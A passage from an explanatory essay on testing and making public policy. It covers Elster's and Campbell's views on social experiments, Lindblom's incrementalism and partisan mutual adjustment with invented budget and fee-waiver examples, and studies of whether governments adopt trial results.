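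One reason is that some measures work only in combination. Someone may believe that an economy would be more efficient without trade unions, employers' associations or any other organised economic groups. A cautious government might test this by abolishing monopolies in one sector at a time. But Elster cites the economists Lipsey and Lancaster, who showed that when an economy fails to meet several of the conditions for efficiency, correcting one failure can raise efficiency, lower it or leave it unchanged. A bad result in the first sector would therefore not refute the case for the full programme.

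Elster's main example is cooperatives, firms that their workers own and run. If a country tries a few and they prosper, their members may be working harder because they know they are part of an experiment. The scheme may also have attracted unusually capable people, or sympathisers may have helped the firms through a crisis. These biases could also run the other way, if the first recruits are reckless or the banks refuse to lend. A lone cooperative that trains its workers well loses the benefit when they leave for ordinary firms, so a few cooperatives might fail where a whole economy of them would succeed. But if cooperatives are good at copying inventions and bad at making them, a few could thrive by copying capitalist firms, while an economy of only cooperatives would stagnate.

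Time creates a similar difficulty, because new institutions gradually change what people want. Elster thought that a reform should be judged by how it works with the preferences it eventually produces. Early results may also be effects of the transition that disappear once the new system is established. Elster cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who distinguished the effects of becoming democratic from the effects of being a democracy. According to Elster's *Consequences of constitutional choice* (1988), Tocqueville aimed to compare established democracies with other established regimes, which requires knowing the net effect of everything that democratic institutions change.

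The partial effect of the fee waiver can differ from its net effect. Free visits bring diabetic patients to the doctor more often, but if the provinces have no spare doctors, other patients have to wait longer, and a count of diabetic check-ups won't include that wait. The two provinces might solve the problem by hiring doctors from the rest of the country, which a national scheme could not do.

Elster concluded that only large, long experiments could lead a society to the best arrangements, and asked why citizens would agree to be experimented on. He answered that people put up with the hardships of a transition when they believe the reform is just. He argued that women got the vote because people found their exclusion degrading, not because a party expected the vote to advance women's economic interests. If he is right, some of the largest reforms began with a judgement about which goals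 to pursue, which no pilot project could have supplied.

### The theory that small steps require

Reformers often defend small steps by arguing that social theory is too weak to support large ones. In their 1979 article "Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All", Goodin and Waldner objected that reformers need theory for small steps too. Dryzek and Ripley took up their argument.

A reformer has to choose the size of the step. A short stretch of motorway may cause so much congestion on the roads leading to it that the government has to build a whole network. Other steps are too small to have any effect. Dryzek and Ripley give the example of the American space programme, which could produce results only with a very large commitment of resources.

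Researchers also use theory to decide what to control for. Campbell and Ross considered the weather and the safety features of new cars because they already believed that both affect road deaths. They compared Connecticut with adjacent states because these share its climate and culture. But drivers who slowed down in Connecticut may also have slowed down across the border, in which case the comparison hides part of the effect. Campbell and Ross saw this problem, but they could not have used a statistical test to decide whether nearby or distant states made the better comparison.

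A ministry also needs a theory of the disease to decide how long a trial should run. Diabetes damages the eyes and kidneys over many years, so a two-year trial of the waiver would record most of its costs and few of its benefits.

Campbell could have accepted much of this. He told officials that an interrupted time series can detect only abrupt and decisive changes, because nobody can distinguish a gradual reform from whatever else is changing at the time. A good experimenter would therefore prefer a large change in a small place to slight departures from existing policy, which are all that Lindblom's official considers.

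To choose controls, an experimenter following Campbell needs enough theory to list the plausible rival explanations, which is far less than a theory of society. Critics can add to the list later, and one of their explanations may overturn the result, but Campbell and Ross remarked that this often happens to laboratory experiments too. According to AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, a summary of Campbell's ideas, he also complained that economists and decision theorists extrapolate from past science and generally fail to correct it using the results of government decisions. On this view, weak theory is a reason to run more trials, because a discipline can't improve its predictions without checking them.

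Campbell had also anticipated several of Elster's points about cooperatives. His 1969 article gives a second list, of reasons why a sound result may not carry over to other settings, including the artificiality of experiments and the peculiarities of the people who take part. He recommended that governments test a reform in the pilot and again in each unit that adopts it, to see whether the effect fades as the reform spreads. A government can also try a whole package of measures in one region, or draw lots among towns instead of individuals, which captures some of what happens when everybody nearby receives the same treatment.

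None of this answers Elster's point about preferences, since a trial of a few years cannot show how people who grow up under a reform will behave. But the results of his large experiments would be even harder to interpret. A country that reforms itself wholesale has no unreformed half to compare itself with, and it will have gone through several booms, slumps and changes of government by the time the new system settles down. Elster also denied that theory could predict the outcome. Citizens might therefore learn whether the reform had worked without ever learning why.

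### When people react to the measurement

Popper noticed that a prediction about society can change the event it predicts. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he called this the Oedipus effect, after the legend in which a prophecy causes the events that fulfil it. A prediction can also defeat itself. If people believe a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, they will sell on the third day and bring the fall forward. Measurements can have the same effect. Reports of Connecticut's 324 traffic deaths in 1955 might have frightened drivers into slowing down even if Ribicoff had done nothing.

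Officials react to measurements too, and they often have more to gain. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, the number of recorded petty thefts rose sharply. Wilson had predicted this, because he was reforming the record-keeping as well. Campbell thought Wilson had to change the record-keeping, because under the old system resentful patrolmen could have created an apparent crime wave by recording complaints they used to leave out. The reorganisation had little visible effect on recorded homicides, which are presumably harder to leave out.

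Campbell warned in 1969 that officials would pursue the indicators and neglect the problems behind them. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he generalized the warning into what is now called Campbell's law: the more people use a number to make social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more its use will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. If the ministry pays clinics for every diabetic check-up, clinics will do many check-ups, but some will last only two minutes. This is a problem for anyone who wants trials to decide policy, because people have the strongest motive to manipulate a result when a great deal depends on it.

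Campbell's remedy was partly political. The administration should collect several measures with different weaknesses, the opposition should be free to add its own, and both parties should audit the basic records, as they do with votes. Methodologists would testify for each side. Campbell wanted rivals with a stake in the answer to check one another, rather than neutral experts to settle among themselves whether a reform had worked. This brings his experimenting government closer to the political reading of reform than one would expect from its use of statistics.

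### Harms too rare to appear

A trial can also produce a reassuring result simply because it was small. Suppose that a harm strikes each participant independently with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* participants escape it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. If nobody suffers the harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is the value of *p* at which such luck would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

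(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a trial with *n* participants produces no cases of a given harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm's rate is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, more than 95 out of 100 such trials would have produced at least one case. A government therefore needs about 30,000 participants, with no cases among them, to exclude a rate above 1 in 10,000. If one case occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same assurance requires about 47,000 participants.

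Suppose 12,000 patients use the fee waiver during the trial and none dies because an overcrowded surgery missed an emergency. The ministry can then rule out a death rate above about 1 in 4,000. Among a million patients nationwide, a rate of 1 in 4,000 would still mean 250 deaths.

This bound may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the cases are independent. When a surgery is overcrowded, all its patients are at risk on the same day, so the 12,000 patients provide less evidence than 12,000 independent cases would. If a single failure would hit everyone at once, as when the insurer runs out of money, the whole trial is one observation. If a harm arises only when the scheme covers the entire country, for example because there are no more doctors to hire, its rate in a pilot is zero however many patients take part.

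## How Lindblom's bargaining produces policy and how unequal power distorts it

If the fee waiver makes other patients wait longer, the statisticians will find out only if somebody has asked them to record waiting times. Lindblom expected such requests to come from the waiting patients, or from an organisation that wanted their support. Because he relied on interested parties to notice what officials overlook, readers have often concluded that he preferred politics to analysis. His 1979 article, "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", corrected this misreading by separating three ideas that readers had treated as one.

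### Small steps, simplified analysis and mutual adjustment

Incremental politics means that policy changes in small steps, whatever method people use to choose them. Disjointed incrementalism is a way of studying a problem, and partisan mutual adjustment is a way for many decision-makers to affect one another. Each can occur without the others. A central bank that raises its interest rate by a quarter of a point takes a small step, but its economists may have run a large model of the economy first, and it doesn't have to bargain with anyone. The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 made a very large change by bargaining.

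Disjointed incrementalism is a set of shortcuts, each of which makes the others less risky. An analyst who considers only familiar options can draw on experience of how they work, and so needs less theory. The analyst can more safely ignore some important consequences if other people are watching for them and the policy will soon come up for revision. Even by Lindblom's standards, it would be careless to ignore the side effects of a policy that nobody would ever look at again.

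Lindblom meant this as advice on how to analyse complex problems. Nobody can analyse one completely, so he wanted analysts to choose what to leave out rather than leave things out by accident. In his paper on the federal budget, he added that some problems are so far beyond human understanding that an official would do better to flip a coin than try to reason out a solution.

Lindblom regarded partisan mutual adjustment as partly a substitute for analysis. No analyst can work out how much a rise in farmers' incomes is worth in higher food prices for city families. If representatives of both groups have to agree on a price support, their terms give some weight to each interest without anyone having calculated the weights. The weights may not be fair. Each side will also study the problem closely, because it needs the support of people who do not share its aims. Lindblom used the term "partisan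 analysis" for analysis produced to persuade them.

### How a deficit comes about

Lindblom gave the federal deficit as an example of a policy that often results from separate decisions without anyone choosing it. In the Congress he described, the committees that authorised programmes worked largely apart from those that appropriated the money, and tax decisions lay outside the budget process. Congress passed a series of appropriations bills, never a whole budget, and each subcommittee looked at its own segment.

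Suppose that in one such year the President asks for $70 billion in spending and expects $70 billion in revenue. The invented events that follow show most of the forms of adjustment that Lindblom distinguished in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965). He divided them into adaptive forms, in which a decision-maker responds to others without trying to change what they do, and manipulated forms, in which the decision-maker tries to get a response from them.

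The President's budget office adapts to Congress even when the office moves first. It leaves out a school-building programme because it expects Congress to say no. Lindblom called this parametric adjustment, because the office treats other people's decisions as fixed.

An authorising committee then approves a programme of rural hospitals. It has no money to give, but towns begin choosing sites, and refusing to fund the hospitals would now hurt the appropriations subcommittee for health politically. The authorising committee has changed the subcommittee's options by moving first, a form of manipulated adjustment that Lindblom called prior decision. The subcommittee avoids cutting a veterans' programme that a neighbouring subcommittee cares about, which is deferential adjustment. It also considers how much the towns would mind a smaller sum and provides $0.5 billion, half of what the hospitals'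 supporters wanted. This is what Lindblom called calculated adjustment, in which a decision-maker weighs the effects on others without simply giving in to them.

Meanwhile the defence subcommittee adds $1.5 billion for bombers. Its chairman wins votes through bargaining, by promising to vote for farm payments if members from farm states vote for the bombers, and through reciprocity, by reminding two other members that they owe him a favour. The farm payments cost $0.8 billion. Another subcommittee takes the same amount out of foreign aid, whose recipients have no votes in American elections. The tax committees, working separately, cut an excise tax at a cost of $1 billion.

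Spending comes to 70 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.8 = $72 billion, and revenue to $69 billion. The government will run a deficit of $3 billion, which nobody proposed and no committee voted on. Lindblom wrote in 1979 that a policy made this way happens rather than being decided. It also has no single rationale, because people contributed to it for different reasons.

Lindblom doubted the budget reformer's conclusion that Congress needs a formal procedure to coordinate taxes and spending. He argued that members generally know when a deficit is coming and have informal ways of coordinating. In his view, deficits probably reflect members' attitudes to fiscal policy and the pressures on them, so a new procedure would produce wiser deficits only if it changed those attitudes or pressures. His argument does not settle whether the $3 billion deficit was a good idea. People who dislike it, such as bankers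 worried about inflation, will start the next year's round by demanding cuts.

Wikisum's *Lindblom*, a set of student notes on the 1965 book, compares this kind of coordination to pedestrians passing one another on the right without being told to. The comparison makes coordination sound easier than it is, because pedestrians all want to avoid a collision, while the chairman of the defence subcommittee may be content if the hospitals are never built.

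### How partisans bring in information

The hospital programme's supporters need the vote of a member who cares about little except a balanced budget. Describing the state of rural health will not move him, so they look for facts that bear on his aims. They find that the government is paying for thousands of patients to travel to city hospitals, and that treating them locally would cost less. The Treasury, which opposes the programme, replies with a count of empty beds in hospitals built under an earlier scheme. Although neither side set out to discover the truth about rural hospitals, the member learns two relevant facts that no official had a reason to collect, and each side has a motive to check the other's figures.

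Partisan analysis can also mislead. Dryzek and Ripley discuss the economist Albert Hirschman's advice to "reformmongers", who draw every political group into supporting a reform by describing it to each in terms that appeal to its narrow interests. Dryzek and Ripley object that this relies on trickery, and suspect that the groups would unite against the reformer if they discovered it. Telling the budget-minded member about travel costs is not trickery if the figures are right. But the reform's supporters have a reason to get them right only if the Treasury can check them and the member is willing to listen to both the supporters and the Treasury.

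### Why rivals might catch mistakes

A simple calculation shows why Lindblom could expect a crowd of partisans to correct mistakes that one careful official would miss. Suppose that a bill contains a flaw and *n* critics examine it independently. If each finds the flaw with probability *p*, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one of them finds it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

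If five critics each have an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw, at least one of them will find it about 83 per cent of the time, because 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. None of them has to be especially clever or care about the public interest.

But people who examine the same bill may have gone to the same universities, and they talk to one another. Suppose there is a probability *q* that they share a blind spot which hides the flaw from all of them. The chance of finding it becomes

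(1 − *q*)[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

If *q*, the chance of a shared blind spot, is 50 per cent, the 83 per cent falls to about 42. Doubling the number of critics to ten raises it only to 49 per cent, and adding more can never raise it above 50. With five critics, halving *q* raises it to 62 per cent. So once there are several critics, adding one who thinks differently helps more than adding many who think like the rest.

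Part of the fall from 83 to 42 per cent occurs because a critic who is blind half the time finds the flaw only 15 per cent of the time overall. If the critics were better at finding the flaw when not blind, so that each still found it 30 per cent of the time overall, together they would find it only 49 per cent of the time.

Critics also object to things that are not flaws. If each of the five has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a sound bill, at least one will do so 67 per cent of the time. Somebody then has to tell the good objections from the bad, and in Lindblom's process the people who do this have their own interests.

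Bendor thought that Lindblom's critique of complete analysis had aged well, but he had a more mixed view of Lindblom's alternative, disjointed incrementalism. He found that it has almost disappeared as a single strategy. Its main parts, which are searching near the existing solution, improving it repeatedly and using many minds, are flourishing in fields such as computer science and operations research. Researchers often combine them with optimisation, choosing the best of the options they have found, which Lindblom associated with his opponents.

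*Jonathan Bendor* (Clausen, 2015) describes a hypothetical example of Bendor's that illustrates the case for many minds. A hospital wants to know why patients miss appointments. It starts with an administrator, a statistician and a doctor, and later adds a patient and a receptionist. The team learns that a reminder 24 hours ahead works better than one at 72 hours, and that some patients have nobody to look after their children. But everyone on this team wants patients to turn up. A partisan has a stronger motive than a team member to find flaws in a rival's plan, but also a strong motive to hide flaws in their own. Bendor's evidence therefore supports independent minds more than it supports bargaining.

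Partisans may also be less independent than Lindblom assumed. *Assessing incrementalism* (Pal, 2011) reviewed five assumptions behind his theory and found that those about weak human reasoning and practical knowledge had held up well. But research on policy networks has challenged the assumption that participants are unconnected. If the hospital lobbyist used to work for the subcommittee and hopes to return, the bill will get less criticism than the number of critics suggests. Work on path dependency, the way early choices constrain later ones, has also challenged the assumption that governments can reverse small steps. A subcommittee will find it much harder to close a rural hospital than to reject the proposal for one.

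Pushback can also change a policy without improving it. According to Wikisum, Lindblom's argument conflicts with work on social choice by Kenneth Arrow, Richard McKelvey and others. Suppose Congress is split into three equal groups and has money for only one of three things. The first group ranks bombers first, then hospitals, then a tax cut. The second ranks hospitals first, then the tax cut, then bombers. The third ranks the tax cut first, then bombers, then hospitals. Two groups prefer bombers to hospitals, two prefer hospitals to the tax cut, and two prefer the tax cut to bombers. Whatever Congress chooses, a majority wants something else, so policy could cycle for years while each group claims to be correcting a mistake. The result may depend on who decides the order of the votes. Lindblom could reply that real groups trade across many issues and stop when the next deal is not worth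 the trouble. This would explain why policy settles, but it would not show that the resulting policy is the right one.

Critics also object that incrementalism lacks goals, favours the status quo, discourages analysis and applies to few problems. The policy scholars Weiss and Woodhouse defended Lindblom in 1992, arguing that the method is neither inherently conservative nor to blame for poor policy, and Atkinson (2011) agrees in *Lindblom's lament*. Incrementalism does not discourage analysis, since partisans produce a great deal of it. It also has goals, because it tries to remedy particular ills, even if nobody has combined those goals into a plan.

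The objection that small steps suit only some problems is harder to answer. Atkinson reports the political scientist Ian Lustick's view that they work best when effects change smoothly with the size of the step, and badly when there are thresholds or when the decision can't be divided, as with a large weapons system. Atkinson doubts that a measured response could deal with a collapsing cod fishery. Lindblom wrote in 1965 that a general endorsement of mutual adjustment would be as misplaced as a general condemnation, but he left it largely to others to say where it works.

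### Scientists as partisans

Lindblom also argued in 1979 that scientists themselves work by mutual adjustment, which bears directly on the comparison with Popper. He cited Michael Polanyi, Imre Lakatos and Thomas Kuhn in support. Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, compared scientists with people assembling a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Each watches the pieces others put down and looks for the next one that fits, and nobody directs them. Lakatos described rival research programmes whose supporters hold on to their central ideas when experiments go against them, until one programme outdoes the others over several years. Kuhn argued that scientists mostly work within a framework their field takes for granted, and that persuasion plays a part when one framework replaces another.

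If science works at all like this, we can't fault politics for not working like a lone investigator who reasons from evidence to a conclusion. The usual contrast between Lindblom and Popper also weakens, because Popper too thought that science is objective because rivals criticize one another's work in public.

Science and politics still differ, mainly in what happens to people who lose the argument. Popper wanted scientists to give up a theory when a test refutes it, but a farm lobby with poor evidence and forty votes may still get its price support. Scientists can also leave a question open for decades, while Congress has to pass its appropriations bills. Both communities coordinate through mutual adjustment, but political participants can win with resources that should not matter in science.

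Appealing to Kuhn creates a problem for anyone who wants mutual adjustment to correct errors. If scientists rarely question the framework they share, partisans may also leave the basic arrangements of their society unexamined. In his later work, Lindblom came to think that partisans did neglect to question these arrangements.

### The privileged position of business

Even in 1959, Lindblom did not claim that every interest has a watchdog powerful enough to protect it. But according to Blokland's introduction to the Social Science Works interview, in the 1960s he seemed to assume that no group had an extraordinary advantage in bargaining, since others would generally organise against any group that became too strong. He abandoned this assumption in *Politics and Markets* (1977), where he argued that business holds a privileged position in every market democracy.

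Companies have more money, expertise and connections than other groups, but Lindblom put more weight on what governments need from them. Private firms decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to employ. A government can forbid a firm to do something but cannot ordinarily order it to invest, and voters blame the government when unemployment rises. Ministers therefore have to offer conditions that make firms want to invest, and they ask the firms what those conditions are, so firms can influence policy without bribing or threatening anyone. The health minister loses some goodwill if the patients' association walks out of the talks about the fee waiver, but the government may lose two thousand jobs and an election if a drug manufacturer moves its factory abroad.

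Lindblom also rejected the defence that firms merely carry out what consumers want. According to Social Science Works, he thought the market leaves managers free to make many decisions that greatly affect other people, including where to locate, which technology to develop and how to treat employees. AI companies also have this freedom. He concluded that market democracies have a political elite, which citizens can hold to account to some extent, though far too little, and an economic elite, which they can hold to account hardly at all.

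This argument explains why governments listen to business, but it is less useful for predicting when business will win. American car makers opposed the Clean Air Act of 1970, and Congress passed it anyway. Firms also disagree among themselves, as when steelmakers want tariffs and the companies that buy steel do not. Lindblom could accept both points, because he thought business faced real opposition on ordinary policy questions and was more worried about questions that hardly anyone raised.

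### Grand issues and scattered vetoes

Lindblom's "grand issues" include the distribution of wealth and political power and the right of corporations to run themselves. In 1979 he conceded that mutual adjustment on such issues is weak or absent. Groups bargain hard over the rate of a tax on profits but seldom over whether private shareholders should own large companies. As long as nobody challenges private ownership, business does not have to defend it. Atkinson quotes Lindblom's remark that on grand issues corporations praise the status quo and so usually try "to confirm rather than to change" what people want.

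This is a serious concession, because mutual adjustment can correct a mistake only if somebody contests it. The claim is also hard to test, since a defender of Lindblom can say whenever business loses that the issue was not a grand one. A Swedish proposal from the 1970s is a fairer test, as it clearly raised a grand issue. Trade unions proposed gradually moving ownership of large companies into funds that employees would control. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983 after fierce opposition from employers, and a later government abolished the funds. Contrary to the bleakest reading of Lindblom, a strong union movement could put the question on the agenda, but the outcome fits his view that business has the advantage.

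Even when an issue reaches the agenda, too many people may be able to block a change. Lindblom had long defended scattering authority among committees, agencies and levels of government. But by 1977, according to Atkinson, he saw the spread of vetoes inside and outside government as the pivotal threat to both mutual adjustment and polyarchy, his and Dahl's word for democracy as it actually exists. In 1979 he counted corporate power among these vetoes.

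As long as mistaken objections are only arguments, others can answer them. But if each of the five critics in the calculation has a veto, a sound bill survives only 33 per cent of the time. The more people who can stop a measure, the more good measures fail along with the bad ones.

Atkinson connects Lindblom's worry with the work of the political scientist George Tsebelis, who studied how vetoes protect existing policy. Suppose that patients pay 15 euros to see a doctor, that everyone prefers a fee closer to their own ideal, and that each participant can veto a change:

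| Participant | Ideal fee (euros) | New fees it would accept | New fees that everyone so far would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' association | 0 | below 15 | below 15 |
| Finance ministry | 10 | between 5 and 15 | between 5 and 15 |
| Doctors' association | 14 | between 13 and 15 | between 13 and 15 |
| Private insurers | 16 | between 15 and 17 | none |

With the first three participants, the fee can fall by at most 2 euros. The insurers' veto rules out any change, even though the other three want a lower fee. These limits apply whether or not the original 15-euro fee was sensible.

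Atkinson thinks this exposes a gap in Lindblom's theory, which explains why governments take small steps but does little to explain why they so often take none. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, an encyclopedia article, notes later research suggesting that governments may also make major changes after a crisis or when the public is aroused.

Lindblom argued in 1979 that central authority often protects inequality too, so giving it the power to overrule the strong may not remedy unequal bargaining. Kings defended the privileges of the nobility, and the state governments of the American South enforced segregation by law. A central authority also has trouble finding out what is going on. Lindblom noted in 1961 that subordinates deliberately misinform those above them. Dryzek and Ripley add that people at the top use their control of information to defend their own position.

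His reply answers those who assume that a stronger central government would be fairer. But central authority can also reduce inequality, as the federal government did when it enforced the Civil Rights Act against those same Southern states. Someone who objects to unequal bargaining may also just want it to be more equal. According to Blokland's account for Social Science Works, Lindblom wanted this too. Blokland compares policy-making to a market that the government has to regulate. On this view, if talks about livestock farming neglect animals and the environment, the government should strengthen the groups that speak for them. But the government depends on the stronger side for jobs, as *Politics and Markets* argues, so it is harder to count on it to strengthen the weaker side.

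### Impaired thinking

In *Inquiry and Change* (1990) Lindblom turned from what people can get to what they are able to think. Biology limits everyone's memory and capacity to calculate, but he was now concerned with the limits that society adds, which he called impairment. He told Social Science Works that elites have learned that violence is an inefficient way to keep their privileges, and that teaching people to respect hierarchy, obey leaders and distrust equality works better. He did not think this required a conspiracy, because the elites come to believe the same lessons.

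Impairment enlarges the shared blind spot in the calculation about critics. If farmers, unions and employers have all learned that some question is absurd or unpatriotic, adding a fourth group that learned the same thing will not help. Lindblom believed the effect was large. Atkinson reports his claims that governments consider an even narrower range of options than incrementalism would lead one to expect, and that understanding improves slowly.

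It is hard to tell impairment from an honest conclusion. Some people have thought about proposals for equality and distrust them because they expect them to fail. Lindblom told his interviewer that more equality would obviously benefit many people, but his opponents dispute this. His case is stronger where people have never heard an argument than where they have heard it and rejected it. He could cite American schools, which he said taught children to vote but also taught them that politics is a dirty business.

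Lindblom proposed to treat impairment mainly by increasing the competition among ideas. Social Science Works records some drastic suggestions, such as ending any right of companies to fund political campaigns, spread political opinions or sponsor research. Lindblom also saw no reason to think that markets would collapse if companies could not advertise their products. He did not discuss one drawback of an advertising ban, which is that it would also remove some useful information, such as news of a cheaper medicine.

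Lindblom hoped that a small number of alert citizens might be enough to protect the rest. Most shoppers never check the price of lettuce, he told his interviewer, but perhaps 5 per cent do, and they keep prices down for everyone. Careful shoppers protect careless ones because a shop charges everybody the same price. But a government can often satisfy its most active critics separately, for instance by exempting their district from a hospital closure, without helping anyone else.

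Lindblom also could not say who would carry out such reforms if leaders and citizens are all impaired. He admitted he was deeply pessimistic about this, though he saw progress when he compared one century with the next. He thought the American Constitution had enormous shortcomings, but the idea of a convention to replace it horrified him because of who would attend and what values they would write into it. His later work therefore made him angrier about existing institutions but not much bolder about changing them. In the same interview, he said he had come to see more opportunities for cautious interventions that people could test, a hope similar to Popper's.

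### The self-guiding society

*Inquiry and Change* contrasts two ideals of how a society might solve its problems. In a scientifically guided society, researchers study what people need and work out how to provide it, and good inquiry should end in agreement on the right answer. In a self-guiding society, people investigate their own problems and decide what they want as they go, with help from social scientists and others. Lindblom preferred the second ideal. He thought nobody can discover people's aims by observing them, because people form those aims partly by arguing and trying things out.

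Ordinary people therefore contribute to the inquiry itself, and Lindblom thought this makes many conventional ideals of scientific problem-solving inappropriate. He did not expect consensus among scientists or the public to produce better solutions. He treated disagreement about ends as a sign that a society is thinking competently.

Popper's society, in which citizens choose the aims and engineers work out the means, does not fit either ideal exactly. Lindblom would also have wondered whether the wide agreement on evils that Popper looked for came from people's own thinking or from what they had been trained to believe. Popper had a good practical reason for wanting this agreement, since a government usually needs fairly broad support to act.

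Disagreement helps only if people can still make deals. Lindblom's later work called for more argument about fundamentals, but the bargaining in his earlier theory worked best when people left fundamentals alone. Pal argues that the earlier theory was modelled on American politics and relied on a strong consensus about values, an assumption that globalisation and "culture wars" have made untenable. Legislators can trade bombers for farm payments when they agree on the basic arrangements of their society, but they may refuse to trade at all if they regard each other's aims as wicked.

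### Lindblom's answers to the four decisions

For Lindblom, anyone who can organise and get a hearing may name the problem. The participants need not all agree that it is the most urgent evil, and may not even agree on what it is. His later work implies that groups without money or allies will often go unheard, and that the largest problems may not occur to anyone as problems.

Experts draft proposed remedies, usually for someone who wants a particular result. Others amend these proposals until enough people accept the terms, as happened with the fee waiver, so the final remedy has no single designer.

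Each participant judges the result by its own aims, and Lindblom saw no need for them to agree. The patients' association and the finance ministry can keep disagreeing about the waiver, and both can use the statisticians' report in their arguments. This will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether the waiver worked, and Lindblom had no procedure for telling a bad policy from one that merely has powerful opponents.

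Everyone with something to offer or withhold has some power to change course. This gives Lindblom's account an advantage over Popper's, because people can press to change one measure without waiting to dismiss the whole government. The finance ministry can reopen the waiver in the next budget, and the doctors' association can threaten to stop taking part. A patient in a third province who now waits six weeks for an appointment can do neither, and has to find an organisation willing to take up the complaint.

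## What governments do with the results of policy trials

Suppose emergency admissions fall in the two provinces with the fee waiver, and the statisticians have ruled out the other obvious explanations. Before the trial, the patients' association gave the waiver an 80 per cent chance of reducing admissions, and the finance ministry gave it 20 per cent. Both agree that a fall of this size is three times as likely if the waiver works as if it doesn't.

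### How far a result should move people who disagree

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, is easiest to apply to odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each side multiplies its old odds by three:

- Patients' association: 80/20 = 4, and 4 × 3 = 12, which is a probability of 12/13, or about 92 per cent.
- Finance ministry: 20/80 = 0.25, and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43 per cent.

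Neither side has been stubborn, yet the finance ministry still thinks the waiver probably doesn't work. The ministry would need three more independent results of the same strength to become 95 per cent confident that it does.

The two ministries may also disagree about how much the result means. If the finance ministry suspects that the health ministry picked provinces where admissions were about to fall anyway, it may consider the result only 1.2 times as likely if the waiver works as if it doesn't. Its confidence that the waiver works then rises from 20 to 23 per cent.

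Two parties can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on the facts. Suppose that extending the waiver costs 10 million euros a year, and that a party values a working waiver at *B* million and a useless one at nothing. If its confidence that the waiver works is *p*, it should support the extension when *pB* > 10, which means *p* must exceed 10/*B*. If both parties value a working waiver at 30 million, each needs to be only a little over a third confident. The trial therefore turns the finance ministry from an opponent into a supporter by raising its confidence above a third, although it still doubts the waiver. But if the finance ministry values a working waiver at 8 million, it would need more than 100 per cent confidence. No trial of whether the waiver works can win its support in that case, because the dispute is about what fewer admissions are worth.

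### Letting a rival's policy fail

When evidence does not persuade a doubter, one option is to let the doubter try something else. *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (Hirsch 2016) models a principal and an agent, such as a minister and the official who carries out policy, who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. The agent is less motivated to work on a policy they expect to fail, so in the model the principal often defers to the agent. The agent then makes a proper effort, and the outcome is more informative.

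An example with invented numbers shows why. A minister wants the fee waiver, but a regional health director prefers text-message reminders. Exactly one of the two policies is sound, and the director is 70 per cent sure that it is the reminders. The sound policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the director works hard at it and 30 per cent of the time if he doesn't. The unsound one succeeds 10 per cent of the time however hard he works.

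If the minister imposes the waiver and it fails after a half-hearted effort by the director, his confidence in it falls only from 30 per cent to 25, because with so little effort it would probably have failed anyway. If she lets him try reminders and they fail despite his best efforts, his confidence in the waiver rises to 79 per cent. Hirsch has called this persuading through failure. The minister has to spend a year on a policy she expects to fail, and if the reminders succeed, she has to reconsider her own view.

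The strategy depends on the shared goal. An official who wants the reminders to succeed will test them fairly, but a party that dislikes a reform's purpose may prefer to run its trial badly.

### American cities that did not use what they learned

A government may do nothing with a result even when nobody objects to it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a UK-based organisation that applies psychology to public services. Most tested a letter or an email, such as one asking drivers to pay overdue fines. On average, the new wording raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15 per cent.

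These measures were cheap, and city staff had helped to design them and had cleared the legal and political obstacles beforehand. Even so, the cities went on to use the tested wording in only 27 per cent of cases. The rate varied as follows:

| Trials in which | Share adopted (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The estimated effect was negative | 25 |
| The effect was positive but not statistically significant | 25 |
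| The effect was positive and statistically significant | 30 |
| The city's contact person had left | 19 |
| The contact person still worked there | 33 |
| The city had created a new letter or email for the trial | 12 |
| The city had reworded one it already sent | 67 |

Staff hadn't forgotten the findings, since 14 of the 15 who reported remembering their results recalled them correctly. DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. A department that already sends a letter every month only has to change the text, while a new letter goes out again only if somebody decides to send it. When cities dropped a new letter, they generally sent nothing in its place.

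Existing letters were not assigned to cities at random, so the departments that had them may have differed in other ways. But the gap was about as large when the researchers compared departments within the same city. They found weaker signs that evidence influences adoption. Cities adopted 38 per cent of the measures with the largest effects and 17 per cent of those with the smallest, but with so few trials this difference could be due to chance.

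City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least useful remedies. Popper worried about politicians who hide their mistakes, and Lindblom about powerful groups that block change, but a better-worded parking fine notice threatens neither. It also has no supporters to complain when the city stops using it. Prominent reforms are more likely to have such supporters, so these results may be a poor guide to what governments do with trials that voters are watching.

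### Brazilian mayors who were willing to learn

The American cities mostly ignored results they already had. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied how political leaders respond to research that is new to them. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on trials in which reminder letters had increased tax payment. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came.

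Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the group that had received no invitation, 32 per cent used reminder letters, and attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 20 points. Some mayors may have acted because they were hearing of the letters for the first time, in which case recommending the letters without presenting the research would have worked as well.

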